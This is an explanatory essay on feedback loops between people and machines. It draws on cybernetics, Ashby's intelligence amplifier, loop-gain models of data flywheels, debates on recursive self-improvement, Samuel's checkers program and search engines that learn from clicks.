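# Feedback loops between people and machines, and whether they amplify machine capability

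## What a feedback loop is and when it amplifies

A feedback loop is a circular chain in which a system's output affects its own later input. Some feedback loops include both people and machines. People use a machine; their data, corrections, payments or improved work feed back into its development; and they, or others, then use the changed machine. Search engines and chatbots both develop partly in this way. The technology industry calls the most familiar case the data flywheel: use produces data, data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. The broader claim that such loops make machines ever more capable, at an ever faster pace, may hold for only some machines. The tools for telling which ones come largely from control engineering and from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication in animals and machines.

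### Loops that correct and loops that enlarge

In negative feedback, the returning signal opposes what the system is already doing, which reduces a departure from a target. The textbook case is the governor on a steam engine. Two heavy balls hang from arms that turn with the engine's shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and the rods that connect them to the steam valve partly close it. If the engine slows under a heavy load, the balls sink and the valve opens again. A household thermostat regulates temperature on the same principle.

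The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, used both devices to explain the idea. He named the new science after the Greek word for a steersman, which also gave us "governor" by way of Latin. A steersman watches the ship's heading, turns the rudder to correct any error, and watches again. Wiener had come to the subject during the Second World War, when he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict an aircraft's path for anti-aircraft guns. The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* points out that the feedback in that case came from the movement of the aircraft, which was outside the machine.

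In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) distinguished two engineering uses of the word "feedback". In an electrical amplifier with feedback, part of the output re-enters with the same sign as the original signal and adds to it, so the feedback is positive. In a target-seeking torpedo, the margin of error at each moment controls the next movement, so the feedback is negative. They reserved the word for the second use and argued that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, because at some point a signal from the goal must direct the action. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the historian of science Andrew Pickering regards this essay as central to the field's foundation.

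Positive feedback enlarges a change in the direction it already has, and the term doesn't mean praise. Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, illustrates the technical meaning with a parent who gives a child a sweet for running into the street. He adds that true positive feedback is unstable and destructive. It can be, but a loop may also enlarge a change somewhat and then settle, and much of the argument about data flywheels depends on that possibility.

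For years cyberneticians worked mainly on regulation. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) complained that they had paid too little attention to loops that enlarge deviations, and he proposed a second cybernetics to study them. In one of his examples, water collects in a crack in a rock, freezes and widens it. The wider crack holds more water, which widens it again. In time organic matter builds up, a tree takes root, and the roots push the rock further apart. The first crack may have been an accident, but Maruyama attributes the outcome far more to the loop than to the accident that started it.

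He also gave a rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart, which is to count the links in which a rise in one thing causes a fall in the next. If the number is even, including zero, the loop amplifies changes, and if it is odd, the loop counteracts them. In a growing city, for example, more people leave more garbage, more garbage leads to more bacteria and disease, and more disease reduces the population. Only the last link turns a rise into a fall, so the loop counteracts changes in population.

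Under this rule, a chatbot's flywheel may or may not amplify. Better answers may bring more users and so more data, a loop that amplifies because it has no reversing link. But better answers may also leave users with fewer mistakes to correct. If the developers train on those corrections, this second loop has one reversing link and counteracts improvement. Which loop prevails depends on their relative strengths. Maruyama also noted that a loop's behavior may change as it grows. For example, capital makes investment possible and investment adds to capital, until profits reach the level at which income tax takes a serious share.

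### A loop that runs through a person

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The feedback loop around it has four steps. The model writes a reply. A person responds by rephrasing the question, pressing a thumbs-down button, copying the answer into an email or closing the window. The company records some of these responses. Its engineers then change the model, usually by training, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its output on example data comes closer to a chosen target. The changed model then replies to other people.

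The last two steps form the return path, through which people's use of a machine changes the machine. This path carries data, corrections, money, and better tools for the machine's makers. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart built his whole strategy on such tools.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a working loop of this kind for chat models. Data vendors, user-experience researchers and content specialists try each finished version through an internal interface and give targeted feedback. The developers also release each version to the public and extract high-quality samples from the millions of conversations it generates. Both the feedback and the samples go through annotation and into the training set for the next version, so the training data reflects the judgments of specialists and annotators as well as what users did. The stated aim is engagement, and a model can become more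 engaging without any gain in capability, which is what a machine can do on a defined task.

One common way to train a model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of actions that earned a higher numerical reward. People cannot score every output, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. To see how users respond to a new version of a product, a company can run an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results.

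Only data the company records can return to the machine, and the machine's own outputs influence what there is to record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists several ways this happens in machine learning. In a sampling feedback loop, for example, decisions based on the model change the relative sizes of the populations in later training data. In extreme cases, one population disappears from the data.

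Much of the feedback that people give to machines is never used in training. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that the meeting is on Tuesday, not Monday, and the chatbot rewrites the message correctly. This is negative feedback in the thermostat's sense, since it removes an error in the current task. But the model's internal numbers are the same after the conversation as before it, so the next user may meet the same mistake.

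Wiener distinguished control from learning in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Wiener on control versus learning* (2010). If past results serve merely as numerical data for regulation, he wrote, we have the simple feedback of the control engineers. If the returning information is "able to change the general method and pattern of performance", we have learning. The post calls this distinction strange, partly because it ties control to numerical data. That seems a fair complaint about the wording, since modern learning systems are also numerical throughout. The distinction is still useful for asking what has changed once the task is over.

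His preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* gives a more concrete example, from work at IBM on machines that play checkers. Such a machine rated each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. While the weights stayed the same, it followed a rigid program, however well it responded to its opponent's moves. At other times it compared those factors with the results of past games and adjusted the weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the machine could defeat its programmer.

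Lasting change can also occur in the person. Someone who has learned to phrase requests well gets better results from the same model, so the pair improves without any improvement in the machine.

### Loop gain

How far a loop enlarges a change depends on its loop gain: the size of the further change that one unit of change causes after one trip round the loop. Call it g, and start with a change of size 1. The first trip adds g, the second adds g times g, and so on:

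total = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Call the total S. Multiplying S by g gives the same series without its first term, so gS = S − 1, and therefore

S = 1/(1 − g).

For a positive g, the formula works only when g is below 1, because otherwise the terms do not shrink and the sum has no finite value. The total effect is twice the first change when g is 0.5, and ten times when g is 0.9. A loop amplifies a change when the total effect is larger than the first change because the change came back round the loop. Growth is runaway when g is 1 or more, since each trip round the loop adds as much as the one before if g is 1, and more if g is above 1.

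Wiener's equation for a negative loop is the same formula with one sign reversed. In his diagram, a motor multiplies its input by A. A second device multiplies the motor's output by λ, and a subtractor takes the result away from the input. The whole loop then multiplies the original input by A/(1 + λA). The product λA corresponds to g, and the plus sign in the denominator is why the effect shrinks. If λA is 0.5, two thirds of the original effect remains.

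For a data flywheel, g is calculated by multiplying one factor for each link. Suppose that 1% more data makes the product 0.1% better, 1% better quality draws 2% more use, and 1% more use produces 1% more data. (These numbers are invented; researchers have measured some real ones on search engines.) An extra 1% of data then generates another 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2%, so g = 0.2. A company that buys 1% more data ends up with 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25% more, and its quality improves by 0.125% instead of the 0.1% from the purchase alone. The feedback is positive but stable, so the total increase levels off at a quarter more than the initial one.

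Economists call each of these percentage responses an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models AI systems that help to develop better AI systems, also multiplies the elasticities along a loop to get its strength. A single weak link can therefore make the whole loop weak. For example, a product whose audience doubles at the slightest improvement still has a gain near zero if the extra data barely improve it. Where several loops lead from a quantity back to itself, their strengths are added, so loops that would each fade out alone could run away in combination.

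### When data pile up

The calculation so far treats data as something that rises and falls with current use. Companies keep their records, though, and last year's conversations may stay in the training set. To allow for that, let use determine how fast data arrive. Write D for the stock of data and Q for quality, with

Q = D^a and dD/dt = k Q^b.

The exponent a is the percentage rise in quality from 1% more data, b is the percentage rise in use from 1% better quality, and k is a constant that sets the basic rate of collection. Putting the first equation into the second gives dD/dt = k D^(ab). The growth of data therefore depends on the product ab, which is the loop gain of the previous example. Starting from a stock D₀, and as long as ab is not exactly 1, the solution is

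D^(1−ab) = D₀^(1−ab) + (1 − ab)kt.

If ab is below 1, data keep growing, eventually like t^(1/(1−ab)), a power of time, but their percentage growth rate keeps falling. If ab is exactly 1, the equation becomes dD/dt = kD, which is exponential growth at a constant percentage rate. If ab is above 1, growth is explosive. The last term is negative, so the right-hand side falls to zero at some finite date, when D is formally infinite.

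Cunningham and colleagues derive the same three regimes for a technology that contributes to its own improvement. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for the case in which the percentage growth rate rises without any increase in outside inputs. They also note that elasticities can change, so a spurt at one time need not last. Nothing real becomes infinite, and a or b would fall long before the date when the model predicts an infinite value.

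Quality follows a different threshold, and quality is the part that bears on capability. Differentiating Q = D^a gives

dQ/dt = ak D^(a+ab−1).

This speed rises with the stock of data only if a + ab exceeds 1, in other words if a(1 + b) > 1. If a(1 + b) is smaller than 1, each year brings a smaller gain in quality than the year before, even while data arrive faster and faster. With b fixed at 2, four values of a give four quite different histories:

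| a | ab | a(1 + b) | Data in the long run | Quality in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | grow as t^1.25 | grows as t^0.125, ever more slowly |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | grow as t^5 | grows as t^2, ever faster |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | grow exponentially | grows exponentially |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | explode at a finite date | explodes at the same date |

The case a = 0.1 is the invented flywheel from before, now left to accumulate. Its quality grows as the eighth root of time, so the product's total running time must increase 256-fold for quality to double. Without any feedback (b = 0, with use constant), it would have to increase 1,024-fold. The loop makes a large difference, but the machine still improves more and more slowly. At a = 0.4, the yearly gain in quality keeps growing while the percentage growth rate falls, so the curve is accelerating by the first measure but not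 by the second.

Old data may also lose their value. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes this decay in its account of the data flywheel. If a fixed fraction δ of the stock in the equations above goes stale each year and ab is below 1, the stock levels off where additions match losses, at D = (k/δ)^(1/(1−ab)). A permanent 1% rise in k raises that level by about 1/(1 − ab) per cent, or 1.25% in the running example. So with decay, the accumulating model has the same multiplier as the simple series.

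### Delay and noise

A signal takes time to travel round a loop, and in a negative loop this delay can make errors grow instead of shrink. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it overshoots badly, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots on the other side, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. They compared this with patients with an injured cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

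Wiener showed that when feedback arrives after a fixed delay, its strength must stay below 1 for disturbances to die out. At a strength of 0.8, a disturbance of 1 produces a correction of −0.8, then one of 0.64, and so on toward zero. At 1.2, the sequence runs 1, −1.2, 1.44, and each correction is larger than the error it was meant to remove.

Delay has a simpler effect in a positive loop, where it postpones the extra effect without changing its size. If a company retrains its model every six months and g is 0.2, the first return of 0.2 arrives after half a year and the next, of 0.04, after a full year, bringing the total to 1.24 of the eventual 1.25. When the gain is above 1, a shorter cycle makes the effect grow much faster. With g at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the latest addition after a year is 1.44 times the original change. With a one-month cycle, it is almost nine times as large as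 the original change.

Burtsev (2026) derives a related limit for AI research in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI to later AI research by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, R. Gains amplify if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If one development cycle takes a time τ, the rate of amplification can approach but not exceed (ln R)/τ. More researchers and computers bring a laboratory closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher R raises it.

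Feedback loops also carry random variation. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) studies conversations between a user and a language model that nobody retrains. In a simplified linear version, each request depends on the previous reply with one sensitivity, and each reply depends on the request with another. The product of the two sensitivities is in effect a loop gain. Li asks how precisely two models can be compared by averaging over T turns. If the product is below 1, the effects of early random variation fade, and the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/T. At exactly 1 the variance grows in proportion to T, and above 1 it grows exponentially. In both of these cases, a longer experiment with the same number of users gives a less precise estimate.

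An A/B test with many users averages out the noise, but it may measure something other than capability. In Li's example, two models each draft emails for 100 users. On routine requests both produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but one produces an excellent draft far more often, so its users grow more ambitious. Of the 90 who continue, 80 return with a difficult request, compared with 10 of 90 for the plainer model. The better model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the plainer model on 30%. Yet the better model's overall success rate in the second round is 72.2%, against 83.3% for the plainer one, because its users bring harder requests. A company that relied on this A/B test would keep the weaker model, even though testing both on the same requests would favour the stronger one.

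### Improvement, amplification and acceleration

A feedback loop improves a machine if the machine does some defined task better after a pass through the loop. The loop amplifies capability if that improvement also causes further improvement. Progress accelerates if the rate of improvement rises. People who discuss feedback often move from claiming one of these to claiming the next, but the evidence for each is different.

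*SalesLoop* (2026) reports on a system that ranks sales leads and learns from sales results. Its developers compared it with a fixed ranking in two provinces for 160 days. Its daily lead over the fixed ranking stayed nearly constant, at about 1.0 extra conversions in one province and 1.4 in the other, so the cumulative lead grew in a nearly straight line. The developers read this as stable improvement with each iteration and no sign yet of diminishing returns. But if each round of learning had built on the last, the daily lead would have widened and the line would have curved upwards. The feedback did improve the ranking, and perhaps kept it up to date as the market shifted, but compounding is not visible in those 160 days.

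Burtsev concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A laboratory that hires more people or buys more chips will speed up even if its loop gain is unchanged, while a loop that has only just passed the threshold may amplify too slowly for anyone to notice. To detect self-amplification, one would have to estimate the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of progress over successive development cycles. Amplification may also be temporary. As a line of research nears its limits, difficulty rises and R drops below 1 again, unless somebody finds a new approach.

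The phrase "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because writers use it differently. Cunningham and a co-author describe three uses in a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Some writers mean any feedback from AI systems to their own improvement, others mean feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others mean growth that needs no people. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the strong version assumes that models keep improving themselves, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the loop loses no efficiency. Lambert accepts that models will become central to their own development, but he expects friction to prevent the other assumptions from holding. As developers add computing power and AI agents,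 he expects more repetition and waste, and a trend closer to linear than exponential.

### The data flywheel as an argument

Spelled out, the case that use makes machines ever more capable needs four premises:

1. Use yields information that the machine's makers lacked.
2. Training on that information raises the machine's capability.
3. Higher capability brings more use, or better information from the same use.
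4. The combined return is large enough to compound.

The first premise is easy to accept early in a machine's use but harder to accept later, when the ten-thousandth person asks much the same question as the first. (In the 1950s, the psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby raised a more basic form of the issue when he asked how a machine could show more intelligence than its designer had put into it.) The second premise can fail even when the first holds, because information about what people like doesn't always show how to do a task. Together, the two premises determine a in the model with exponents.

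The third premise sets b. The value of b could be high if better machines attract harder requests, as happened with Li's email users, because harder requests may teach a machine's makers more than routine ones. It could be low where the machine already does everything people need, or where people keep using it out of habit.

The fourth claim is about size, and the first three can all be true without it. In the strict sense, it requires ab to reach 1. On a weaker reading, in which the yearly gain in quality only has to keep growing, a(1 + b) > 1 is enough. *Structural Dissolution* (2026) asserts the strict version, or something close to it. It describes a "data refinement loop" in which activity yields data, the data improve a model, and the better model draws more engagement and richer data, which improve the model again. It claims that data in such a loop show increasing returns, because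 each additional unit improves the model in all its future interactions.

That reasoning confuses whether a record can be reused with how much each additional record helps. A record can help in every later conversation, which is a real advantage over a tonne of coal, but the millionth record may still help less than the thousandth. In the invented example, every record is perfectly reusable and a is 0.1, so each tenfold increase in data raises quality by about 26%. Going from a thousand records to ten thousand requires nine thousand new records, and the next 26% increase requires ninety thousand.

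Zhang and Zhang also assume increasing returns, but in economic utility, and they accept that technical measures such as prediction error typically show diminishing returns. Their main result about the flywheel is that if firms learn from data efficiently enough relative to how fast the data lose value, equal competitors cannot remain equal, and one of them ends up with the market. Such a loop amplifies a lead over rivals. The leader could take every customer even if its machine barely improved, as long as its rivals' machines improved even less.

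Use and quality can rise together without either causing the other. Maruyama imagined two companies, Eisen Iron and Dexter Tool, that buy from each other. When a ship industry develops nearby, both expand at the same time, but neither company's growth causes the other's. A chatbot company with new investors may be in the same position. It spends the money on more computing power and more advertising, so its model improves and its audience grows in the same year, and both would have happened even if the company had kept no logs.

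## Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The flywheel argument depends on use yielding information that a machine's makers lacked. Without that information, the machine could never contain more than its makers had put in. Ross Ashby worked on this problem through much of the 1950s. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), he proposed a machine that would solve problems too hard for any human, especially social and economic ones, and argued that people of ordinary intelligence could start building it at once.

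Ashby noted that intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200, so waiting for a genius would not help. The Romans, he supposed, sometimes thought of breeding stronger slaves for heavy engineering work, but the real gain came when Watt turned to sources of power outside human muscle. A workman in the 1950s could use a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. If intelligence were amplified by the same ratio, Ashby wrote, a brain-worker would have an IQ of a million. That figure means little, since an IQ score places a person within a population and doesn't measure an amount of anything. The rest of the paper depends on selection, which he could measure.

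### Solving as selecting

Answers are easy to produce. A doodling child might write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has thirteen symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 characters, the equation is one of 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³. Air molecules turn left or right when they collide. Ashby treated these turns as binary digits and calculated that a cubic centimetre of air spells out the equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child and the air produce false equations just as readily. As the child learns mathematics, he becomes more selective and writes fewer equations, because he stops writing the false ones.

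Picking one item from N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits of selection, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each answer halves the field. Picking from two items takes one bit, picking from eight takes three, and the child's equation takes about 73. Ashby thought all problem solving was selection of this kind. For example, a child taking an intelligence test must find the right word among all possible words, and a government setting economic policy must find an arrangement that keeps prices or unemployment within limits.

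### The stoker and the secretary

Ashby used an analogy with physical power to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. A medieval engineer, he suggested, might have said of levers and pulleys that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. His effort only lifts the coal into the furnace, where it burns, makes steam and turns the wheels. Neither the lifting nor the burning violates the conservation of energy, but the burning releases far more energy than the lifting used.

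A designer can amplify selection if his own small selection sets off a larger one. For example, a gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates out the stones. Company directors appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff.

Ashby measured the selection in one such case. A man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He decides on Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Both selected the same plumber, but from sets of different sizes.

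This kind of amplification differs from that of a feedback loop. The secretary's selection is 15.6 times as large as her employer's, but no feedback increases it further. The extra selection comes from the directory, whose compilers had already matched names to numbers, so the directory corresponds to the coal.

Ashby made the degree of selection depend on the set of alternatives, just as the information in a message depends on what else the sender might have said. To a secretary who doesn't know that her employer was choosing between two plumbers, the name "Green" picks out one subscriber from 50,000. Measured that way, the message already carried 15.6 bits, so one might also object that nothing grew, but the employer still gets a number that he could not have supplied himself.

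### Selection by equilibrium

To make a machine do the larger selection, Ashby joined two systems, X, the part of the world with the problem, and S, the solver. Information about X reaches S through one channel, and S acts on X through another. The designer first states the conditions he wants X to meet. Ashby's example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 people out of work, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The designer then builds S so that it comes to rest only when X meets these conditions. Until then, S keeps disturbing X with random changes, perhaps from a noisy vacuum tube.

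The two systems together can stay in one state only if each of them can. S keeps changing until the conditions are met, so any state that lasts must satisfy them. Ashby called this a power of veto, and he also proved the result as a theorem in set theory. The theorem shows only that if the process settles, it has found a solution. The process may never settle, and the states S tries along the way could be bad for people living in the economy.

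Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Intelligence Amplification* lists the parts that such a machine typically needs. One system generates alternatives, and another selects among them by a criterion from outside. The designer need not know the full range of alternatives. Information circulates between the two systems only until an alternative meets the criterion, whereas a data flywheel is supposed to continue after each success.

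Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components, each with a needle, that acted on one another through interlocking feedback loops. The machine was meant to keep all four needles stable at the centre. If a bystander changed the connections so that the needles drifted away, it switched to other settings, one after another, until the needles were stable again. It had about 300,000 combinations of settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers without knowing which would work. Finding a single workable combination would be a selection of about 18 bits, or fewer if several would work.

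Ashby worried for years about whether this counted as amplification. According to the dated summaries on ashby.info, he wrote in December 1947 that an "intelligent" machine must adjust more parameters than its design had specified, and that it was unclear whether his own machine did so. Ashby (1951), in *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, described evolution and the homeostat as information-amplifiers. In a 1952 entry in the same volume, he put the homeostat's amplification factor below 1 and claimed to be the first to point this out. Ashby (1953), in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, wrote, "The homeostat does not amplify." A cross-reference beside that entry leads to a page from 1954, where he wrote that it does.

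So he changed his mind at least twice, and ashby.info's *Amplifier*, which collects the entries under that keyword, gives his verdicts without his reasons. He may have changed his mind because the answer depends on what counts as the designer's contribution. If it includes the whole table of random settings, the homeostat only picks out something Ashby had already supplied. If it includes only the target and the wiring, the machine does most of the selecting. In the 1956 paper, Ashby considers a similar objection, that all the variation in the trials seems to come from the designer. His reply was to take the variation from an independent random source, a role he assigned to the table in the homeostat.

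A random source supplies candidates but no information about which ones are good. That information has to come from X, through the channel to the solver. For a machine that learns from its users, the users are part of X.

### How long the search takes

A machine that eventually finds every answer may take too long to be useful. Ashby spent about half of his paper on this problem. When an answer has several components, the number of combinations is the product of the number of possibilities for each, so it grows exponentially with the number of components.

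Ashby's first illustration overstates the difficulty. He imagined a chessboard with ten men a side, each with six possible moves, and asked how long it would take to examine the next two moves by each player. He answered nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second. But that calculation allows all ten men to move at once. In chess a player moves one man at a time, which gives about 60 choices a turn. Two moves by each player then make 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences, which would take 13 seconds to examine at the same speed.

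His other example is sound. Suppose that an answer has a thousand components and each can take a hundred values. The time depends almost entirely on whether the searcher can test the components separately:

| Method | Trials or questions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, one a second | 100^1000 = 10^2000 | more than 10^1992 years |
| Every combination, a million per microsecond | 10^2000 | more than 10^1980 years |
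| Each component separately, one value a second | 100,000 | about 28 hours |
| Questions that each halve the field, one a second | 6,644 | under two hours |

Testing each part of a solution separately turns an impossible search into a day's work, while using a machine a trillion times as fast makes practically no difference. According to ashby.info, Ashby recorded a numerical example of this effect in his journal in January 1948.

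A component can be tested separately only if some signal shows whether that component is right. Ashby hoped that social and economic systems often divide into parts that affect each other little, at least for a time, but he admitted that nobody had adequately explored whether they do. User feedback often applies only to the whole output. For example, a thumbs-down on a long answer doesn't show which sentence was wrong.

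Another of Ashby's ways to shorten a search is to search in a model instead of the real thing. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. The method is worthwhile if translating the problem into the model, searching there and translating back takes less time than a direct search. In Ashby's experimental economy, it would also avoid experimenting on the citizens.

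Any regularity in the problem also helps, because it rules out possibilities. Four separate chair legs could move in 24 independent ways, but once joined in one chair they can move in only six. In aircraft design, small changes in shape usually cause small changes in strength or lightness, so a designer can move fairly directly towards the best shape. Chess is harder, because moving a rook one square can change the value of a position abruptly. Prior knowledge helps in a similar way. For example, on a small grid of acceptable and unacceptable squares, a searcher who knows that the acceptable ones cluster needs about 2.4 trials on average, compared with 3.6 for someone who searches blindly.

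The least possible time follows from information theory. If one person goes through N objects one at a time while another calls out "reject" or "accept", most of the calls will be "reject", so each conveys little information. The most efficient method is to ask whether the right object is in one half of those remaining, so that both answers are equally likely. Finding it then takes log₂ N answers, the same as the number of binary digits needed to label each object. Ashby claimed only that the exponential figure was not enough to rule his method out, not that real problems would come close to this minimum.

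### Where the extra design comes from

The idea that a machine might beat its programmer at chess appeared in print before Ashby wrote about it, for example in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950). In "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" (1952), Ashby asked more generally whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. A traditional argument for the existence of God assumes that it cannot.

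Ashby's answer, according to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, was that it can if the designer enables the machine to use information from its own experience. Part of the design then comes from the environment, and the designer does not create this additional information, just as a stoker does not create the energy in coal.

Arthur Samuel of IBM soon had a working example, the checkers program that Wiener described. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that the program needed 8 or 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than its programmer. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions. Samuel tried two ways of making it learn.

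The simpler method was rote learning, in which the program stored positions with the scores it had worked out by looking ahead. When a later search reached a stored position, the score already included the earlier look-ahead, so a three-move search could have the depth of a six-move one. The program collected positions from games against itself, games published in books, and games against many people, including several checkers masters. With about 53,000 positions in memory, it played very good openings, but Samuel rated it only a better-than-average novice. Its middle game had hardly improved, and he estimated that improving it significantly would take at least twenty times as many positions, which would require an "inordinate" amount of play.

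Samuel's second method adjusted the scoring formula. At any time the formula used 16 terms from a list of 38 he had written, such as measures of mobility and control of the centre. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for the position with a score based on looking further ahead, and changed the weights of the terms to reduce the difference. In self-play, one copy, Alpha, kept learning while another, Beta, kept its formula fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. After 28 games, the program was close to the level of what Samuel called "a better-than-average player".

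Early versions of the program compared scores from before and after a change in its weights, and its learning swung back and forth. Samuel likened this to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. The program also gave spectacular moves credit that belonged to the quieter moves that had made them possible. This was a practical form of Ashby's problem with components.

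People contributed to this loop at several points. Samuel supplied the rules and the terms, and he fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers. Other people contributed through their games. Samuel recalled in a later epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), that learning from books was much faster than learning from play against people. AlphaGo Zero, a much later Go program, learned without any human games.

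Samuel's program supports Ashby's main point, since it outplayed its designer, but it gives little support to the idea that such learning compounds. Rote learning continued but very slowly, and weight learning, according to the epilogue, was faster at first but soon approached a plateau. A second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a new scoring method that greatly improved the program's play, though the program still could not outplay masters. Eventually even weaker players found its blind spots and led it into positions it handled badly. Samuel concluded that the program's improvement had been "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the procedure.

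### What a supervisor can control

Ashby's best-known principle, the law of requisite variety, limits what any controller can do. Variety is the number of distinguishable states something can take, and can also be expressed in bits. Ashby stated the law in his journal in 1953 and summarised it as "Only variation can force variation down". A thermostat that can only turn a heater on and off is no help in a heat wave, because it has no response that cools the room.

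In a simple version, D different disturbances can occur, the controller has R different responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The controller then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R, so at least log₂ D − log₂ R bits of variety remain. If a machine can go wrong in 64 ways and its supervisor has four possible corrections, at least 16 outcomes remain, or 6 − 2 = 4 bits. Ashby similarly concluded that an organism can control an environment no larger than itself, with size measured by how much information it can handle.

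This makes correcting a machine's errors much harder for its supervisor than preventing it from acting. A stop button produces the same outcome, no action, whatever the machine was about to do. This breaks the assumption in the calculation, so one person with one button can halt a very complex machine. But the person still has to know when to press it. If a machine writes a thousand drafts an hour and its supervisor can read twenty, the other 980 either go out unread or have to wait.

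The supervisor can also delegate, as Ashby's directors did when they appointed a personnel manager. Developers do something similar when they use a reward model. In Ashby's terms, this is selection amplification, because a limited number of human choices determines a selector that makes many more. An error in the selector's criterion is amplified too, as the give-away checkers example suggests.

### How much a rating can carry

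Ashby's picture of one person calling out "accept" or "reject" to another is close to how a user rates a chatbot. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit, so a billion ratings carry at most a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. That is roughly two hundred books of 100,000 words each, stored as uncompressed plain text.

Ratings carry a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If a fraction p of the answers is good and users rate them accurately, the average information per rating is

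H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

As a machine improves on a fixed set of requests, this quantity shrinks:

| Share of answers that are good | Bits per rating | At most, from a billion ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 125 MB |
| 90% | 0.47 | 59 MB |
| 99% | 0.08 | 10 MB |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1.4 MB |

As the machine improves, it can thus learn less from the next rating, unless people start to bring harder requests. It can learn even less when users agree with one another about the same answer, and careless users add noise.

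Other kinds of feedback can carry more information. A user who types out the thirteen-symbol equation from Ashby's example supplies up to 73 bits, the same as the maximum from 73 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. This may be one reason Samuel's program learned faster from books. A win or loss carries at most one bit for a whole game, while a book shows a master's choice at every turn, and each choice among eight legal moves carries up to three bits. Samuel's games averaged 34 moves a side, so at that rate a game of average length could supply about 100 bits about how one master plays.

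The ratings themselves convey at most 125 megabytes, excluding the conversations that people rated. This does not limit capability. Thirty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick one item from a billion, and if that item is a good training method, the effect may be enormous. But then most of the content comes from whatever produced the billion candidates, such as existing text, computation or the work of engineers. The ratings select among those candidates, which is the stoker's role.

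A machine's ability compounds only if what it finds also makes it better at finding other things. Ashby's secretary could keep Green's number on a card and save time on the next call to Green, but finding a dentist would take as long as before. She does many times more selection than her employer, but the loop gain is zero. Ashby noted in 1954 that learning is worthwhile only when the disturbance will be repeated. On the journal page where he decided that the homeostat does amplify, he also considered how to design a machine that builds a machine, which comes closer to a compounding process. His 1956 theorem, however, concerns a solver that stops once it has an answer. It supports the claim that a machine can select more than its designer did, but leaves open whether human feedback would make the machine better at selecting with each pass through the loop.

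## Search engines that learn from clicks

Unlike Ashby's secretary, a search engine can sometimes use clicks on one query to improve the results for another. Search engines also provide the best causal evidence on the data flywheel, because many people enter the same queries, the engines log the clicks, and one company let researchers remove part of its data while the rest of its system stayed the same. Most of the studies test the second premise of the flywheel argument, that training on users' information makes the machine more capable. An experiment with Google and Bing users also tests the third, that a better machine attracts more use. Combining the two effects gives an estimate of the loop gain.

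### How a click changes a ranking

A search engine keeps an index of web pages. When someone enters a query, a program scores the pages that might fit and lists them from the highest score down. Google's first scoring method, PageRank, used only the links between pages. Google began to use records of clicks in 2001, as Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) recount in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*

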